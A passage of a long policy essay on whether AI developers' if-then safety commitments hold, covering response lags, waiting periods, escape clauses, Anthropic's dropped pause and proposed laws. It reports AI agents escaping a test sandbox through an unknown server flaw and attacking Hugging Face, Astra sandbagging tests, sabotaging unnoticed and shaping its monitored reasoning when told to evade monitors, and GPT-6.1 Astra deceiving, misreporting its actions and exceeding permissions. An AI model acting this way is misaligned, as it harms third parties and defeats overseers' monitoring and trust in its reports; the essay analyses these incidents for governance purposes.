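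Outside help could shorten the lag. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government help, which makes this a poor task to leave to a company's own commitment. Smaller developers would struggle even with lower levels of security. Painter describes companies at the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 staff, and one person told him that meeting the requirements might mean moving the entire team onto security and halting its other work. He would like somebody to make strong security cheap and easy for such companies, which would help them whether or not they adopted an if-then rule.

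### Harm during a test

So far the danger has come from people who misuse or steal a finished model. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, happened while OpenAI was still measuring what its models could do.

In the test, the models had to solve difficult hacking problems. To see how capable they could be, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get out.

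*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's investigation. The activity that led to the attack went back to May. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, 12 days after the main attack began and a week after the peak ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

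By then Hugging Face had itself stopped the attack. It did so two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The agents worked faster than either company. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that after one agent worked out how to get files from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others were using the method within hours. About 700 eventually took part. OpenAI has accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

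A rule that applied only to releases would not have helped here. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it had left them off because they would have spoiled the measurement. Good elicitation often requires turning safeguards off. A model may therefore first be able to do damage while it is being tested for dangerous capabilities, so the developer has to contain it before knowing how capable it is.

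OpenAI's remedy was to respond much faster. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. This is a small if-then rule that defaults to caution, and its false alarms do little harm because stopping one experiment for an afternoon is far less disruptive than stopping a company's research. The monitoring itself is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

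To address the same problem, Amodei proposes legislation that would require a company to assess the risks when it starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, as well as when it sells one.

### Twenty-seven days with Astra

OpenAI's next test came within weeks. Its framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, which a model reaches if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

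| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and related models |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety requirements |
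| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with its most advanced hacking functions held back |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came a day after the company reached its conclusion and days after the test results. The wording of the trigger gave OpenAI more time, because the company acted when it could no longer rule out the Critical level. If it had waited until it could declare that Astra was at that level, it would have had two days before the release date instead of 27, or would have had to delay the release.

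The Hugging Face incident partly explains the early response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week training pause as a response to that incident, so the threshold did not cause all of the delay. The work also built on safeguards that OpenAI had been adding with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as "High", the level below Critical. OpenAI had 45 days to prepare for the release counting from the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, or about seven months counting from February.

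In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, giving the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, makes those results less comforting. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. It also had more control than Sol over the written reasoning that the monitors read. OpenAI had spent the summer extending that monitoring while preparing to release a model that was harder to monitor than the previous one. OpenAI notes that these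 findings come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and that in its alignment tests overall Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

The limits on release were partial and short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a small set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. A group of testers got the strongest hacking functions, with wider access for defenders planned later. OpenAI withheld those functions quickly because it already had the access controls to do so. The restriction also depended on the ordinary version refusing what it was supposed to refuse.

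Astra shows that a company can respond within weeks when it has prepared and the required response is mostly more monitoring, better refusals and tighter access. But the trigger left no buffer, because by the time OpenAI ran the tests, the model that might be at the dangerous level already existed. OpenAI was adding safeguards to a model it had already built, which is feasible when hacking tools sit behind a filter but would be much less feasible if someone had already stolen the model.

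Governments can also move quickly. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June 2026. However, the public already had the model during those days.

### Bonds that paid after the pandemic had spread

In 2017 the World Bank set up an automatic trigger for a different kind of catastrophe by selling $320 million of pandemic bonds. Investors received generous interest, but they would lose some or all of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. Nobody would need to hold a meeting or raise funds during the outbreak.

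The bonds would pay out for a coronavirus only if the outbreak had lasted 12 weeks and killed at least 250 people, with at least 20 deaths in a second country, and the number of cases was still growing. China reported the first cases of what became Covid-19 on 31 December 2019 and had recorded more than 250 deaths by the start of February. The firm that checked the conditions confirmed on 17 April 2020 that the outbreak had met them, 108 days after the first report, when well over 100,000 people had died. The bonds and some related contracts then released about $196 million for 64 countries.

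An earlier Ebola outbreak, which began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, killed more than 2,200 people. The bonds paid nothing because it did not kill at least 20 people in a second country.

Each condition had a purpose. Investors didn't want to lose their money over an outbreak that would die out on its own, and the 12 weeks gave everyone time to see whether it would. The designers accepted a slower response in exchange for fewer false alarms. Making the payment automatic removed the delay of deciding, but the trigger they wrote added a longer one. The delay was particularly harmful because an outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks.

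Some AI thresholds are met only if a change lasts. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. Waiting would make the finding more reliable, but at that speed three months of checking would delay the response by the equivalent of 15 months of 2024 progress.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is meant to build in a delay beforehand. Amodei proposes that a company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Like a compute cap, the rule would apply whatever the safety tests showed, so nobody would have to detect a danger first. Researchers would use the time to study the new model before the company uses it to help build the next one.

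Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Security and safety researchers may use the model during that time, once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei has said the period may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

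Arithmetic shows why he calls this a speed limit. If each generation takes a year to build, a 75-day wait makes the cycle about a fifth longer. If AI speeds up research so much that each generation takes one month and doubles the measured capability, the same wait stretches the cycle to about three and a half months. For a safeguard that takes a year to build, the trigger could then be set at about 9 percent of the dangerous level, compared with 0.02 percent without the wait. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to only about a month and a half, and the trigger would have to be set at about 0.3 percent.

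That calculation is too generous, because it assumes that nothing improves during the wait. In practice, people and older models carry on with capabilities research. The AI Futures Project has tried to allow for this in its model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
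| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland stresses that these figures are the middle of very wide ranges. They also rest on favourable assumptions. The estimate for the longer period assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, while the estimate for the shorter one assumes that Anthropic continues its experiment throughout the period of rapid progress. The difference between the two rows is more reliable than either row alone, because errors in the underlying forecast probably affect both in the same direction. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait.

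Anthropic's other measure, postponing the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks, does less to slow capabilities in this model. Because the company's smaller-scale research continues, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The main benefit of the postponement may be the time it gave staff for security and safety work. The company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. The number of issues fixed is little evidence of how serious they were, but this kind of work shortens the time needed to respond to a later trigger.

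A waiting period would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a company can keep testing a model while it waits. It also doesn't stop anyone from stealing the model. And someone still has to decide which models have "significantly greater" capabilities. If only large advances trigger a waiting period, a company could make the same progress through many small updates and never have to wait.

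Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on what the researchers find. If they discover a problem that takes a year to fix, the agency would have to use its power to extend the wait, relying on evidence at most three months old.

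## Whether the commitment holds once the trigger is reached

A fast response helps only if the developer starts it. In the cost model, the rule with good parts did better than restricting now only if the developer was more than about 77 percent likely to honour it. That likelihood depends on how much keeping the promise is still worth to the developer when it has to act.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

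Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how a government can sincerely announce a good plan and later have good reason to drop it. In one of their examples, the government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But if they build on the plain anyway, the town needs protection and a dam may now be the best choice, so people who expect this ignore the announcement.

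The government's aims have stayed the same throughout, and it has learned nothing it didn't expect. To see what changed, let x be the number of houses, π the amount of flood protection the government later provides, and S the overall benefit to society. People decide how much to build by guessing π. A government that could bind itself beforehand would choose π so that:

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0

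A government that decides after people have built takes the houses as given, and chooses π so that:

∂S/∂π = 0

When a government decides whether to keep a policy, the policy's effect on what people did earlier no longer counts. This is time inconsistency in its strict sense, where a rule that was best when the government made it is no longer best for the government that has to keep it.

A promise to pause AI development has the same structure. The developer gets much of the benefit early, when worried engineers agree to join, critics soften and officials decide that legislation can wait. By the time a model reaches the trigger, these people have already made their decisions, and the developer is mostly left to consider what it would lose by pausing.

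The cost model gives a rough estimate of the penalty needed to make the developer keep its commitment. Restriction costs the developer 10, and the developer bears a twentieth of the loss of 100. If the danger is real and the response has a 90 percent chance of coming in time, restricting saves the developer an expected 4.5, which is 5.5 less than it costs. The developer will therefore break its commitment unless it would lose more than 5.5 in fines, staff and trust by doing so.

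Damage to reputation can be part of the penalty for breaking a commitment. It works best on an institution that makes similar decisions repeatedly, as a central bank does when it sets interest rates. An AI developer may believe that the next model will decide the race, in which case its reputation afterwards matters much less to it.

### Escape clauses

The first commitments already came with escape clauses, in case a less careful rival kept going. Their terms have varied:

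| Text | When the developer may loosen its rules | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggested wording, 2023 | A less careful rival is close to more capable models, and other options have run out | Tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
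| Anthropic's second version, October 2024 | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI's second framework, April 2025 | Another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, check that it adds little risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

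Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's exception widened. In 2023 it covered something close to a war, but a year later an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards was enough. OpenAI's condition is narrower in one respect, because the rival must already have released its system, while Anthropic could act on a forecast. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy then made the exception the starting point for its costliest safeguards.

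The case for an escape clause depends on what rivals would do. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a rival would cause the same catastrophe even if the careful developer stopped. Stopping then prevents only a fifth as much expected loss, 18 instead of 90. Society should still want the pause, because the pause itself causes a loss of only 10. If the chance is above about 89 percent, the pause causes more loss than it prevents, and the careful developer gives up its position for very little benefit.

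The developer's own calculation is much less favourable to stopping. At 80 percent, stopping saves it only 0.9, so the penalty needed to make it keep its promise rises from 5.5 to 9.1. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to believe that its rivals are reckless, and under all four texts it makes that judgement itself.

A commitment can also be weakened by a clause that binds the developer only while its rivals keep similar promises. If there are four rivals, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, the developer remains bound about 66 percent of the time. That is below the 77 percent the cost model requires, even if the developer never breaks its word. With two rivals, the figure would be 81 percent. A conditional promise is therefore most useful when few companies are near the frontier and each can see what the others are doing.

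### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic's first policy contained a commitment in bold type, quoted by thezvi, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to scale outpaced its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. The version of 24 February 2026 removed this commitment. Semafor describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and reports that a board member contrasted the more flexible new system with being tied to the mast.

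Anthropic's main reason was a collective-action problem. It argued that the level of risk depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the change was a U-turn.

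Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else in return. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow.

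They approve with reservations, because they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to solve the collective-action problem. A Risk Report that describes the risk as unacceptable but justifies deployment would have much less effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They are less alarmed than other critics partly because they never thought a pause was likely.

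thezvi's complaint is that people relied on the promise. He reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state hackers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, adds that the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones.

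Much of this is testimony about private conversations, but some of it has support from inside the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks the new policy is better, conceded that the original text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He said that this showed poor judgement, including his own, and deserved criticism. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Evan Hubinger, another employee, told a sceptic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He now says he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

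The two sides partly agree. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. thezvi says almost nobody wants the company to carry out a pointless pause just because it promised to. The critics object to the idea that a company with a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't have to answer for breaking it. Public anger was the only means of enforcing these commitments, so a company that treats the anger as evidence that commitments are a bad idea has misunderstood how they were supposed to work.

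A defender can reply that the promise was already failing to achieve its purpose, since few rivals had adopted anything as strict and strong regulation had not arrived. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how the political environment would look by 2026. If it had left the promise in place until a model reached the trigger, and only then found a reason to continue, outsiders would have had less warning and more reason to complain. thezvi grants this too, and thanks the company for saying so in advance.

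The critics still have the better case about what happens if Anthropic reaches a threshold first. The 2024 clause required it to stop unless another developer was passing a threshold without proper safeguards. thezvi says that Anthropic is now willing to go first, which slightly overstates the change, because version 3 still promises a delay if the company has clear evidence that nobody else is close on automated research. But such evidence is hard to get, and the 2024 clause made stopping the default when evidence about rivals was lacking. The change also went beyond the details of a policy that everyone expected to evolve.

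Strictly speaking, Anthropic has not broken a commitment after its trigger was met. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, when it could not rule out that a model needed them. It withdrew its promise to pause before admitting that any model had reached the levels that would have required a pause. The difference is cost, since Anthropic could keep selling the model with filters and tighter security but not under a long pause. The cost model uses a fixed chance of compliance, but this record suggests that the chance falls as the restriction gets more expensive.

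### Holding back without a trigger

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests, and in some of them it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking first. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

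No published capability threshold required this decision. The problem was the model's conduct, and the company used its own judgement about how much misconduct to accept. A list of dangerous abilities written in 2023 would probably not have included it, which supports Karnofsky's view that developers need room to respond to what they find.

The decision also required OpenAI to give up fairly little. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. By then OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, having cut off the models' internet access. The company was under intense scrutiny after months of incidents with its agents, and releasing a model known to exceed its instructions might have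 done it more harm than holding the model back. OpenAI itself judged that one version fell short of its standard and that the next one met it. Its agreements with outside evaluators dated from the day before the launch, too late to give them much say.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next big training run raises similar doubts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The author still believes that something changed, because the company had already disclosed the delay to investors in its listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. This suggests that legal liability could help with enforcement by making a company's claims about its commitments more believable.

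Investors did not obviously punish the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, notes that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise is little evidence of how investors viewed the essay. It does at least show that a six-week delay need not alarm shareholders, though nobody has tested a delay of a year.

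The companies may soon face harder choices. In late November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), summarising an Axios report, said that staff at both companies had described some unreleased models as more capable and harder to control, and had said that some might never reach the public. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories or stopping the training of more advanced ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable ways to control them exist. Neither company had committed to stopping.

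### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

A legislature might bind a developer that cannot bind itself, but existing laws mostly require a company to write its own rule and follow it.

| Text | Who sets the capability threshold | What follows when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | Whatever its published framework prescribes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The company | Whatever its published framework prescribes |
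| EU Code of Practice | The company, using tiers of risk and a safety margin | It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |

The fixed numbers in SB 53 determine who must publish a framework, not when anyone must stop. A model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The company must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what safeguards it applies, and it must then comply with that framework.

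A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law therefore makes it riskier to ignore a promise but does little to discourage companies from rewriting one, as Anthropic did in February. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November.

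New York came closer to a real trigger in 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 appears to be a similar law. Laws of this kind rely mainly on public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, none of which by itself prevents a model's release.

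The European Code goes further by requiring a decision. A company that signs it must define tiers of risk, largely by capability, and must not go ahead with a model unless it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures that can include withholding or recalling the model. This is an if-then rule, but the Code doesn't set the threshold. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which could be enough to change its decision.

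### A government power to block models

Amodei argues that governments had reason not to write triggers into law in 2023 and 2024, because it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law passed then could easily have imposed pointless duties. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. By June 2026 he thought the time for such laws had come. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's own framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophe.

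The bill that Anthropic circulated in October was much narrower. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relies on Politico, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to cost over $1 billion, or kill or severely injure more than 50 people, and it would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

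This sets out a trigger and a consequence, with numbers. But it has no buffer, since the danger must already be imminent, and a developer that may have crossed a threshold would be free to carry on. Evidence like that METR gathered about Anthropic's research would not meet the standard, because it made a crossed threshold plausible but did not show imminent catastrophe.

The draft would also forbid any other federal agency from halting a model on its own. The government showed in June that it could act without such a law, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. After that, a company would understandably want a judge involved, and so might anyone who fears political favouritism. But the requirement would delay a response that may be urgent. Charlie Bullock, of the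 Institute for Law and AI, initially called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a rival House bill.

On 30 November, Amodei went further. As Lifland quotes him, government should be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases if they "present an unacceptable risk to the public", with a well-defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei would also slow the frontier by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the original if-then commitment, but with a government in charge. Because the same rule would apply to every American developer, none could use the excuse that domestic rivals are racing ahead.

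Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment cannot settle them. Bullock doubts that Anthropic is sincere. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, the October draft, and that the draft contained none of the sensible measures in the essay. Amodei has said that passing the kind of law the essay describes will be one of his top priorities. As an easy test, Bullock proposes writing that bill and asking Anthropic in public whether it supports it.

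Congress has several other proposals to choose from. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would override state laws. The House bill that Bullock prefers, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's sponsors are rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would, without waiting for a trigger, permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules.

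The November elections made some legislation more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democrats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs and far from enough to override a veto. Donald Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces". His administration's answer is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology companies signed on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the penalty for breaking a promise stays about the same.

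Writing the trigger into a statute would not end time inconsistency either. Kydland and Prescott were writing about governments, and a legislature can repeal a trigger as the danger approaches, just as a company can, but it must do so in public and by a vote, which is slower than editing a policy document.

### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 percent

In December 2012, with unemployment at about 7.7 percent and its interest rate almost at zero, the US Federal Reserve said it would keep the rate there at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent. The promise also required that the Fed expect inflation one to two years ahead to be at or below 2.5 percent, and that the public's long-term inflation expectations remain stable. The Fed then had to decide what to do as unemployment approached 6.5 percent.

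The promise was meant to encourage immediate borrowing and spending by assuring people that interest rates would stay low. It had the problem Kydland and Prescott described. Once the economy had recovered, the borrowing would already have happened, and the Fed might prefer to raise rates earlier than promised to keep inflation down.

Unemployment fell faster than the Fed had forecast. The committee that sets interest rates had considered its unemployment threshold consistent with a first rate increase no earlier than mid-2015, but unemployment had fallen to 6.6 percent by January 2014. Part of the fall came from people who had stopped looking for work, whom the statistic does not count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate overstated the improvement in the job market.

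The Fed loosened its wording in stages. It had always described 6.5 percent unemployment as a threshold and not a trigger, so once unemployment fell below that level, it would start to consider raising the interest rate but need not do so. In December 2013 it said it expected to hold the rate until well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, it dropped the number and said it would look at a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial conditions. Committee member Narayana Kocherlakota voted against the new wording, partly because he thought it would make policy less certain.

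The Fed abandoned its unemployment threshold shortly before reaching it, even though it was a public institution with a strong reputation, no competitors and an indicator that an independent agency published every month. It had good reasons, similar to Anthropic's, because a single threshold had turned out to be a poor summary of a complicated situation. But the Fed kept to the purpose of its promise. It did not raise the rate until December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent, so anyone who had borrowed in 2012 relying on the announcement got at least what the Fed had offered. People who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause cannot yet say that they got what it had offered.
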